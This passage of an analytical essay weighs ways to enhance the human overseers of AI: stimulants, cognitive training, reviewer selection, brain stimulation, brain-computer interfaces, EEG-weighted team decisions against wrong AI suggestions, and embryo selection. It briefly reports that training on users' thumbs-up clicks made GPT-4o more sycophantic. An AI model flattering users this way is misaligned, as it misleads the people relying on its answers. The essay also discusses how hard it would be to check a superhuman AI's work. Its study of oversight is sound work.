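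This was one small trial, and it is puzzling that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on d-amphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. But other evidence also suggests that high performers benefit less. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people who had a poor one to begin with and impaired it in people who had a good one. Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, offer the explanation that performance peaks at a moderate level of brain chemicals such as dopamine, so a dose that moves one person toward the peak can push another past it.

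On this evidence, simple tests can't identify who will benefit from the drugs. The knapsack participants also took four standard tests, including ones for reaction time and working memory. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would change their performance on the knapsack problems. This is also a reason to doubt that the meta-analyses' averages, which come from similar tests, apply to oversight.

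Chess players slowed down on stimulants too. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 39 men played 15-minute games against a computer program matched to their strength. On all three drugs they thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games they did no better than on placebo, but when the researchers left out the games lost on time, the players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from ECNP, a European society for drug research, compares the gain to having the white pieces in every game, which is worth about 5%.

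Leaving out the games lost on time overstates the drugs' benefit, because the drugs caused the slowness. The 5% gain might still be relevant to a reviewer with no deadline, but most reviewers have a queue. Mihailov and Savulescu also doubt that the players were thinking more deeply. They suggest that the drugs mainly stopped amateurs from moving too hastily, a habit coaches already teach beginners to avoid. A laboratory could seek the same benefit by setting a minimum time for each review.

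An exam is the closest thing to a test of ordinary office work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and answer questions on them the next day. Out of 72 points, students who took only placebos averaged 37.8, those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9. The differences were not significant, overall or on the questions requiring inference. But with about 25 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.21, so it is only weak evidence that the drug doesn't help.

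### Tired reviewers

Stimulants are more useful for bringing a tired person back toward normal than for making a rested person better than usual.

*Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* reports that crew members reacted faster during the night on either drug than on a placebo, and missed fewer signals on modafinil. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways* (2026), people stayed awake for 36 hours and then took a working memory test. Modafinil made them faster and more accurate, while caffeine mostly kept their performance from falling.

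Missing fewer signals would help someone who watches AI agents overnight and has to respond to alarms. The benefit is less certain for someone who spends a long shift judging difficult answers, because these trials measured vigilance and short-term memory rather than judgement. A more alert rater would plausibly be less inclined to reward an answer just for being long, one of the biases that tiredness may worsen.

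Repeated doses of modafinil may not prevent performance from declining during prolonged sleep loss, and they could also lead to overconfidence, according to *Sleep deprivation* (2026), a review of the field. A reviewer who feels fine but is too tired to judge a piece of code will probably approve it instead of passing it to a colleague.

Sleep is a better remedy than stimulants where the schedule allows it. Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that naps maintain the performance of sleep-deprived people better than modafinil or amphetamine. Shorter shifts and coffee are also easier for an employer to arrange than prescription drugs, which are legally controlled.

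Some clinicians are more enthusiastic about stimulants. *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers* (2025) recommends considering them in nearly every case where there is no medical reason not to, and describes them as extremely effective against fatigue. But it recommends long-acting stimulants only once the person is sleeping well.

Restoring a tired reviewer can at most bring them back to how well they work when rested, so a laboratory that staffs its shifts properly has little to gain from it.

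### Cognitive training

Drugs wear off, so a mental exercise that permanently improved attention or reasoning would be more attractive. Whether one exists depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a person did not practise. Transfer is near if practice at remembering digits makes someone better at remembering letters, and far if it makes them better at finding a flaw in an argument. A general brain-training course would need to produce far transfer to help overseers.

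There is little sign that cognitive training improves performance on tasks unlike those practised, an effect called far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses, covering working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that involve physical exercise. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. Far transfer was small at best, and it fell to zero once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and publication bias. This held for children, adults and older people.

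Their paper also explains why early studies looked so promising. A typical study had about 20 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.9 or larger. Reliably detecting a more realistic effect size of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Small studies that report a significant benefit have therefore usually either overestimated it or found one by chance.

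Newer studies have not changed this conclusion much. *Cogmed cognitive training for working memory* (2025) pooled 11 trials of one training program for adults. Working memory was better immediately after training, but only a small verbal benefit remained two to six months later. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) found a lasting effect of 0.02 on far transfer, meaning performance on tasks unlike those practiced, but its participants had mild cognitive impairment, so the result may not apply to working reviewers. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that transfer is limited and addresses the narrower question of whether practice on one type of memory task helps with a second type more than the reverse. Half of the 55 studies it collected involved no more than about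 seven hours of training.

A more favourable review, *Cognitive and neural outcomes of executive function training in healthy adults*, covers 26 randomised trials and reports gains of 0.6 to 1.7, which would be very large if they applied to oversight. But the trials averaged only about 53 people, so they are open to the problem that Sala and colleagues describe. The reliable gains were also in working memory and inhibitory control, which are close to what the exercises train.

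Since near transfer does happen, training for reviewers should look as much like reviewing as possible. They could practise on AI outputs that contain known errors, then find out which errors they missed.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied forecasting tournaments in which people estimated the probability of geopolitical events. Less than an hour of training in judgement improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. That is impressive for such short training, but a percentage change in a forecasting score can't be compared directly with the effect sizes above. Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, whereas someone who approves an AI's research plan may never find out whether it was sound.

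### Choosing better reviewers

A laboratory can also select abler reviewers instead of trying to enhance the ones it has. Sala and colleagues note that people with high cognitive ability are more likely to excel in several fields, because they learn and process information faster. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, the two people excluded for doing too well scored higher without the AI than the average participant did with it.

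Some simple arithmetic gives the likely size of the gain. If scores on a selection test follow a bell curve, the top tenth of candidates average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their advantage at reviewing will be smaller, because no test measures reviewing skill perfectly. To estimate it, multiply 1.75 by the correlation between the test and reviewing skill. The table gives the expected advantage over unselected candidates, as an effect size, for two possible correlations:

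| Candidates chosen | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Top tenth | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Top hundredth | 0.80 | 1.33 |

Even hiring the top half on a mediocre test would do slightly better than methylphenidate's 0.21. A laboratory that hired only the top tenth could match methylphenidate using a test with a correlation of just 0.12. The obvious test is a sample of the work, made up of AI outputs whose errors the laboratory already knows. This measures a candidate's correction rate directly, and the laboratory could do it during an ordinary hiring round.

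These figures assume that the laboratory currently hires at random. One that already recruits specialists would gain less. Strict selection also leaves few reviewers. The top 1% of 1,000 candidates is only ten people, and AI systems are producing more work to review each year. Selection also suits questions that have a right answer better than questions about what people want, since people who are unusually good at finding bugs, for example, have no special authority on how a chatbot should talk about grief.

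Like the pill, selection gives a one-off gain, but a much larger one. An effect size of 0.88 would offset roughly 21 months of AI progress at 100 Elo points a year, or about ten months at twice that rate. Giving the chosen reviewers stimulants probably wouldn't add much, because the drugs seem to help high performers least.

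## Brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces

Electrical devices offer another way to change the overseer. Some send current into the brain to try to improve memory or attention. Others read brain activity to let people communicate faster or to detect when someone is probably making a mistake.

### Weak currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it changes how readily they do. To improve working memory, experimenters usually target the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. As a placebo, they use sham stimulation, in which participants wear the same electrodes and feel the same initial tingling, but the device soon switches off.

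*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone did the same mental exercises, with either real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation improved working memory by an effect size of 0.19 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32), close to that of methylphenidate. On the earlier conversion, this gain would offset four or five months of AI progress at 100 Elo points a year.

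That is generous, because the benefit was clear only on the tasks people had practised. On other memory tasks it was smaller and could have been due to chance. A reviewer would have to complete a course of memory exercises while wearing electrodes, and the most reliable gain would be a slightly better score on those same exercises.

The evidence for tDCS without the training is more mixed, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses disagree about whether it helps working memory at all. Experimenters can vary the current, its duration, the position of the electrodes and the task, and Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, describe the best settings as still unknown. With so many combinations and mostly small trials, some will look successful by chance. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign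 that small studies had inflated their average, but they didn't search dissertations, preprints or trial registries, where disappointing results often end up.

A related method uses a current that alternates at a chosen frequency, often one that matches a natural brain rhythm. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) combined 56 sham-controlled studies and again found small benefits. Neither method looks more promising than hiring overseers who score in the top half on a mediocre selection test.

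### Turning brain signals into words

Brain-computer interfaces have made much more impressive progress, though mostly on the different problem of giving people with paralysis a way to speak or use a computer.

The best-documented user is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, the electrodes record nearby neurons, and every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then turn the sounds into the most likely words, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read the sentence aloud. Because the system decodes attempts to move the mouth, it is far from being able to read private thoughts. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*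 (2024) describes an early version.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that a man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words with it and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

The table compares his results with those in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), which studied a different person with ALS. Both systems used a 125,000-word vocabulary, and each study had one participant.

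| Test | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, attempted speech | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Card and colleagues, set sentences, using his voice | 30.6 | under 1% of words |
| Card and colleagues, set sentences, mouthed silently | 49.7 | 3.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, everyday use | 56 | 8% of sentences rated incorrect |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |

Accuracy improved greatly in three years, but speed did not. The man communicates at 56 words a minute, roughly as fast as an ordinary office typist and about a third of the pace of conversation. That is transformative for someone who could no longer speak intelligibly, but a healthy reviewer can already talk and type, and would need brain surgery for a method slower than speech.

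Few people have tried implants of this kind. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025) found 15 studies of electrodes implanted in the brain's outer layer for communication, covering 29 cases of ALS, stroke or spinal cord injury. None of the patients had functional use of their arms and legs.

Companies are now running their own trials. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active trials, one for controlling computers and robotic arms and one for restoring speech, and an upcoming trial for restoring vision. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the speech trial had reached its third participant by September 2026. The same month, Paradromics announced that the first recipient of its fully implanted device had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. She received it in an early feasibility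 study, which tests whether a device works in a handful of people.

All of these trials aim to restore a lost ability. They provide very little evidence about enhancement because the participants start from a much lower baseline. Even an implant that brought every participant up to the speed of normal conversation, which would be a major medical advance, would not improve on what most reviewers can already do.

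### Would a faster link let people keep up?

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, wants to do more than restore speech. According to Vance in *The Merge*, he thinks brain implants could lead to humans and machines merging. The argument is that people think quickly but communicate slowly, through mouths and fingers, so a direct link to the brain would remove the bottleneck between them and AI.

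Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, questions the assumption that people finish thoughts faster than they can express them. Jiang bases much of the argument on a survey by Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), which estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second across tasks as different as typing, moving and remembering.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome of the task, so in typing it counts which key is pressed but not how hard. A very fast typist at 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, conversation at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second, and the implant user's 56 words a minute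 carry about 5.

If the estimate reflects a limit on how fast people form intentions, adding electrodes will bring diminishing returns. More electrodes can make decoding more accurate and less tiring, but the user still has to decide what to say next. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a vast number of electrodes might eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

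There are good objections to treating 10 bits a second as a limit on thought. Every measurement passed through a human body, so none can rule out a faster stream inside the brain. Jiang accepts that this is an open question. The figure also leaves out a huge amount of processing. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while the brain and body handle grip, balance and dozens of small corrections. Bits are also a poor measure of meaning. "Same bug as last week" is a short message, but it may convey everything a colleague needs if they remember last week.

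Jiang argues against the hope of a much faster inner stream of thought partly on evolutionary grounds. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but their rhythms kept much the same frequencies, possibly because the brain has to stay in time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. A brain built to run a body might have little use for intentions that arrive a thousand times faster than the body can act. This argument is suggestive, but it can't establish how fast someone could think about a proof while sitting still.

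For oversight, the exact number matters less than how a reviewer spends their time. Suppose a reviewer examines a program for two hours and then dictates 300 words of comments, which takes about two minutes at conversational speed. An interface that transmitted the comments instantly would save less than 2% of the total time. It would save even less if the reviewer only had to approve or reject the program, because that verdict is a single bit.

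Getting information in takes longer. At 250 words a minute, one of the 5,000-word stories from the 2022 sandwiching experiment takes 20 minutes to read. Nobody has shown that an implant could shorten that by delivering text to a healthy person faster than their eyes can, let alone that they would understand it. Neuralink's vision trial is for people with severe vision impairment. On uploading knowledge directly, Jiang argues that physical skills such as playing the piano can't simply be copied between brains, because they depend on the learner's own muscles and senses. He sets aside whether facts and concepts could be copied, though these are what a reviewer who doesn't know contract law would need.

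Thinking is the main limit on hard problems. People could read the knapsack problems in the stimulant trial within seconds, but they found the best answer only about half the time. Even with a connection to the screen a thousand times faster, they would still have had to work out which items to choose.

### Reading a reviewer's confidence

A more modest use of brain signals is to estimate whether a person's decision is likely to be right. This requires no surgery. The person wears a cap of electrodes that records electrical activity at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

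Early systems tried to decode each person's decision from the EEG and then combine the decisions of a group. They did worse than a majority vote among the same number of people pressing buttons, because a button press is almost never misread. Researchers at the University of Essex had the better idea of letting people press the buttons and using the EEG to decide how much weight each vote should get.

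Each person first makes a few hundred decisions with known answers, and a classifier learns which patterns of brain activity tend to accompany that person's correct and incorrect decisions. For each new decision, the classifier estimates the probability that the person is right, and this estimate is used as a weight, w. The group answers yes if the sum of w × d over all its members is positive, where d is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. If one person says yes with a weight of 0.8 and another says no with a weight of 0.6, the group answers yes, whereas a simple majority vote would be tied.

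Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, showed people a crowd of penguins for a quarter of a second and asked whether there was a polar bear among them. Weighting each person's answer using EEG and response times beat a majority vote, mainly in groups with an even number of members, where ties are possible. Weighting answers by how confident people said they were worked nearly as well. The brain-based weights did better than the confidence weights in groups of two, four, six and eight, but worse in groups of five and seven.

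The brain signals had a clearer advantage when people could influence each other. In another experiment, pairs of participants saw each other's answers and confidence after every picture. Their stated confidence then became a poor guide to whether they were right, while the brain-based estimate still worked. Their initial answers were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 23% for a separate group working alone. A laboratory could respond to this finding without using EEG, by having reviewers commit to a verdict before they discuss it with each other.

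In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with two military-style scenes, with ten people in each. Participants had to decide whether a figure in a dark corridor, or one approaching an outpost at night, was wearing a helmet or a cap. Combining EEG, response times and stated confidence beat a majority vote in both scenes for groups of two to eight. Adding EEG to response times and stated confidence helped less consistently at the outpost, where the figure came into view gradually and the brain's response had no sharp starting point. The response would presumably be at least as hard to time in a reviewer who gradually becomes suspicious of a long document.

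Brain-based weights can also help combine people with an AI. In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* (Valeriani and Poli, 2019), ten people and a face-recognition network looked for a particular face in pictures of crowds. The network was right 84.4% of the time and the average person 72.3%. Only a quarter of the pictures contained the face, so answering "no" every time would have scored 75%. But people found 57% of the faces present, and the network found only 42%. Groups that combined people, brain-based weights and the network were up to 35% more accurate than the network, the average person or equally large groups without technology. People improved on the network by finding faces it missed, so their contribution may shrink with a better network.

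### When the AI's answer is wrong

The most relevant experiments for AI oversight put people in virtual reality, looking through the camera of a drone in poor light. A coloured marker showed whether an AI thought the object ahead was a target, and participants had to decide for themselves. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested 17 people and then simulated teams of eight from their recorded decisions. When the AI was wrong, the different ways of reaching a team decision scored as follows:

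| Method | Correct when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% |
| Brain signals alone | 68.3% |
| Best individual | 82.6% |

Using the brain signals raised the correction rate by 26 percentage points over a majority vote. The researchers attribute this to the wrong marker changing people's decisions without erasing what they had seen. About a quarter of a second after the marker appeared, activity in visual areas still distinguished targets from other objects, even in people who then followed the AI.

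An alarm based on this result could reduce over-reliance by warning reviewers when they were about to approve something their own brains had registered as wrong, but it would miss errors their brains hadn't registered. Recognising a vehicle is automatic and takes a fraction of a second, whereas someone who reads past a subtle flaw in a proof may have no correct perception for the electrodes to recover. The best individual also beat the brain signals by 14 points, which is another argument for selecting good reviewers.

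The follow-up *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) suggests a remedy that costs almost nothing, which is to delay the AI's suggestion by a few moments. When a fast AI gave wrong answers, teams of eight were 74% accurate, and adding brain signals raised this to 82%. On the earlier conversion, that gain equals about 78 Elo points, or nine months at 100 points a year. When the AI's wrong answer came after a delay, teams of eight reached 100% without brain signals, apparently because people had time to form their own impression first. The slower AI was also more accurate overall, so the delay may not explain the whole improvement.

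The most recent experiment is less encouraging. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, asked 23 people to do a similar task without AI suggestions. In poor light, the classifier distinguished correct from incorrect decisions with 61% accuracy, which the researchers compare with a chance level of 50%. But people were right 78% of the time, so labelling every decision correct would have been more accurate. The classifier detected only 46% of the errors.

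Even this weak signal helped break ties, because errors in the weights partly cancel out across many people. On evenly split votes in poor light, brain-based weights gave the right answer 57% of the time in teams of two and 88% in teams of 16. Asking people how confident they were did better, reaching 99% in teams of 16. In good light, where people made few errors for the classifier to learn from, accuracy on tied votes fell to about 10% in teams of eight with brain-based weights.

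Baker and colleagues point out that brain signals are available before a person answers, while stated confidence comes afterwards. That could matter to a drone operator with two and a half seconds to respond, but someone reviewing code for two hours can spare a few seconds to rate their confidence.

The experiments simulated all of these groups from recordings of individuals or pairs, and none involved long documents, code or proofs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that such systems have mostly been tested on quick visual decisions between two options. The experiments so far provide better support for some inexpensive habits, such as asking reviewers for their confidence and hiding the AI's verdict until they have formed their own, than for fitting reviewers with electrodes.

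### Neurotechnology as a way to stay in control

Some people in AI expect much more. In July 2026, Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that within a couple of years people will communicate with AI mainly by thinking, and that AI will then feel like an extension of the user instead of a coworker they struggle to keep up with.

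The essay imagines a researcher in 2027 who wears a headband while reviewing an AI agent's work. The researcher is confused by the labels on a plot and irritated by a paragraph. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns these half-formed reactions into written instructions and sends them to the agent, which starts fixing the problems before the researcher types anything.

If this worked, it could help with oversight. Reviewers notice many small things that they never bother to write down, and an AI that received all of them would have a much fuller picture of what people want. This would also help someone who supervises many agents and spends the day issuing short corrections.

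But a person's reaction is not yet a judgement. Jiang distinguishes between brain activity that a machine can decode and a message that the person has recognised and approved as their own. The brain prepares words the person never says and actions they go on to cancel. Sending decoded thoughts automatically skips the person's approval, and restoring that step makes them the bottleneck again. A law that requires a human to authorise a decision would presumably also require them to know they had authorised it.

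Decoding errors would also be hard for the recipient to notice, because language models turn uncertain signals into fluent sentences. In the home trial by Card and colleagues, the system decoded one sentence as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which the user rated mostly correct. He could see the text and fix it, but an agent receiving an automatic stream of thoughts would act on the sentence as decoded. The decoder is an AI model, so the overseer would be relying on one AI to pass on instructions about another.

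Using these reactions as a training signal would be even riskier. Momentary pleasure at a flattering answer is more like a thumbs-up click than a considered rating, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that training on such clicks can make a model more sycophantic.

Interfaces have one advantage over pills in that their decoders can improve along with AI. Card and colleagues improved accuracy by replacing an older kind of neural network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models. New sensors may also help. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that the start-up Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound instead of implants. The gain from an interface could therefore keep growing until it transmits thoughts as fast as the user forms them.

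## Genetic enhancement of intelligence

Genetic enhancement would produce people who are more intelligent from the start, whereas drugs and electrodes are meant to improve the adult brain. Its best-known advocates in AI are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They want the world to halt AI development first, and consider making humans much smarter the most promising of several investments to make afterwards.

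The aim of this plan is to produce better alignment researchers, who try to work out how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. More intelligent people would presumably also be better at rating AI outputs, but that would be a side benefit.

### The case for smarter researchers

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the popular idea of having AI do the alignment research. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best humans would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that its human overseers would have no way to check that its solution was safe. They would rather give the problem to smarter humans, who at least start with ordinary human motives.

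They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only believed they did. People somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might even reach the point where the ideas they expected to work did work.

The case for enhancing overseers' intelligence is weakest in its assumption that intelligence brings self-knowledge. Intelligence tests measure how well people solve puzzles, not whether they can give up a favourite theory. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the writer TsviBT, who works on human intelligence amplification, accepts that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but argues that this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that smarter people see more dangers as concrete.

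TsviBT's own case rests more on the supply of ideas. A destructive AI is easier to build than a reliably beneficial one, so extra ideas should help careful developers more than reckless ones. If the first superhuman AI could kill everyone, researchers can't learn by trial and error and have to understand the problem in advance. People would also have less reason to gamble on superhuman AI if millions of geniuses were curing diseases.

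Some of those geniuses would presumably join AI companies and speed up the development of dangerous systems. TsviBT answers that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing that is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. But this assumes the extra brainpower would fix society's incentives before it made AI more dangerous.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement on sale. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and chooses an embryo to transfer to the uterus. For embryo selection, a laboratory also reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score for a trait. To do this, the laboratory counts the embryo's copies of many genetic variants, multiplies each count by how strongly that variant is associated with the trait in large studies, and adds the results. The parents can then choose the embryo with the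 highest score.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much this would raise a child's expected IQ. Their model implies that the average gain over a random embryo from the same couple is

gain = 15 × r × m / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and r is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in IQ that the polygenic score explains. m is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of several random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings' polygenic scores having half the variance of the general population's.

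The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so r was about 0.21. A typical IVF cycle yields five usable embryos, and selecting among them gives a gain of about 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 that Karavani and colleagues report. The table shows the gain in IQ points for that score and two more accurate ones.

| Embryos | Score explains 4.3% | 14% | 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
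| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain in intelligence. A more accurate genetic score helps more, but it has to explain four times as much of the variation in intelligence to double the gain.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues give the example of a couple of average intelligence who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Their child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125, and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. That range optimistically assumes that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all the genetic influence. The researchers also tested a much more accurate score for height on large families with adult children. According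 to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

### Scores within families

Polygenic scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Carmi Lab explains that among strangers, a score partly reflects ancestry and the home environment that parents provide. Siblings have the same ancestry and parents, so these factors don't help anyone choose between embryos.

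Measuring the accuracy of genetic scores within families lowered the expected gains from embryo selection. *Embryo selection*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that the genetic variants used in these scores could explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence, which would allow a gain of 9 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from the newsletter The Infinitesimal, instead used a large study of siblings, which put the limit at 14%. That reduces the gain to 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's score typically changes when they retake an IQ test a month later.

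In September 2026, the start-up Nucleus Genomics presented a model that it says explains about 19% of the variation within families, which is above that limit. The company calculates an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that without selection, parents would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain is only about 7.2 points.

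The 14% limit may be too low because short tests measure intelligence poorly, which makes genes seem to matter less. One test that geneticists often use has 13 questions and a reliability of about 0.61, where 1 would mean no measurement error. If the tests in the sibling study were equally unreliable, the corrected limit would be about 23% (14% divided by 0.61). Some evidence also suggests that scores are only modestly less accurate within families. Another company's score lost only about an eighth of its correlation with test results when researchers compared siblings instead of strangers, though the company has kept its method secret.

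None of these estimates comes from following children born from selected embryos as they grow up. In September, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

Taking the 7 points at face value gives an effect size of 0.47, or about 93 Elo points on the earlier conversion. That would offset 11 months of AI progress at 100 Elo points a year. A laboratory could get a slightly larger gain, 0.53, without waiting for children to grow up, by hiring the top tenth of candidates on a mediocre selection test.

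### Iterated selection and gene editing

Producing people much more intelligent than Einstein would require far larger gains. One proposal is iterated embryo selection, described in an Effective Altruism Forum entry of the same name. Scientists would sequence embryos in the laboratory, pick the best, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat the process. This would fit several generations of selection into the time before a single birth.

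If each round added 7 points, six rounds would add more than 40. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up some of the variation it works on. The scores also come from people in the ordinary range of intelligence, so nobody knows whether they would still predict anything 40 points beyond it. A more basic problem is that scientists have not shown that eggs and sperm made from stem cells can produce a healthy human child, though they have made working ones in mice.

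Embryo editing would change the DNA directly. Children have already been born after editing with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, but that experiment targeted a single gene, whereas thousands of variants influence intelligence, each very slightly. Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. Because embryos inherit DNA in long stretches, a score can use a variant that doesn't affect intelligence itself but is usually inherited with one that does. An editor would have to find and change hundreds of the variants that affect intelligence, without causing damage elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this is possible in a human embryo.

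Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a reading list on the book's website, includes a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argue that adults might be able to raise their intelligence significantly this way. But the editing tool would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons, and many of the relevant genetic variants may have their effect while the brain is still developing. Nobody has shown that editing makes an adult more intelligent.

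### The wait for a working adult

Suppose a couple conceives a selected child in January 2027. The child is born that October and could start work at these dates:

| Starting point | Date | Years after conception |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, aged 18 | 2045 | 19 |
| Graduate, aged 22 | 2049 | 23 |
| Researcher with a doctorate, aged 27 | 2054 | 28 |

A prodigy might start several years earlier, but iterated selection and large-scale editing would need years of development before the first conception. In October 2013, MIRI's *New Paper* announced an analysis of embryo selection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and a child conceived that month would still be only 12.

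If the length of tasks that AI systems can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow more than fivefold during the nine months of pregnancy. If AI systems gained 100 Elo points a year, they would gain 2,300 over the 23 years until the child graduated, compared with 93 for the embryo selection. Even an enhancement of 2.5 standard deviations, or 37.5 IQ points, is worth only about 560 Elo points. It would make up for the wait only if AI gained no more than 24 points a year. Extending either trend for 23 years makes little sense, but better assumptions would not close the gap.

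Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate enhancement, agree that it cannot run alongside AI development and would not address a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem. They therefore say that the AI companies have to shut down first, and that people who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown.

The plan therefore depends mostly on the halt. Every country able to build advanced AI would have to stop for roughly 25 years before the first enhanced graduates could start work. TsviBT lists stopping AI progress among problems that nobody knows how to solve. If a halt did last that long, existing researchers would also have the extra decades to work.

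### Weak and strong enhancement

TsviBT thinks most effort should go into strong methods, which would add more than 2.5 standard deviations of intelligence, rather than weak ones, which would add less than one. This could seem backwards, because a small improvement should be easier than a large one.

But TsviBT suspects that much of that ease is an illusion. The hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who knows that can probably develop a strong method. Embryo selection is weak today, but the evidence that it works is also evidence that iterated selection could work. Stimulants, by contrast, improve alertness or focus, and higher doses eventually make things worse. Small improvements of the same kind don't add up either, since a city, for example, can remove the lead from its water only once.

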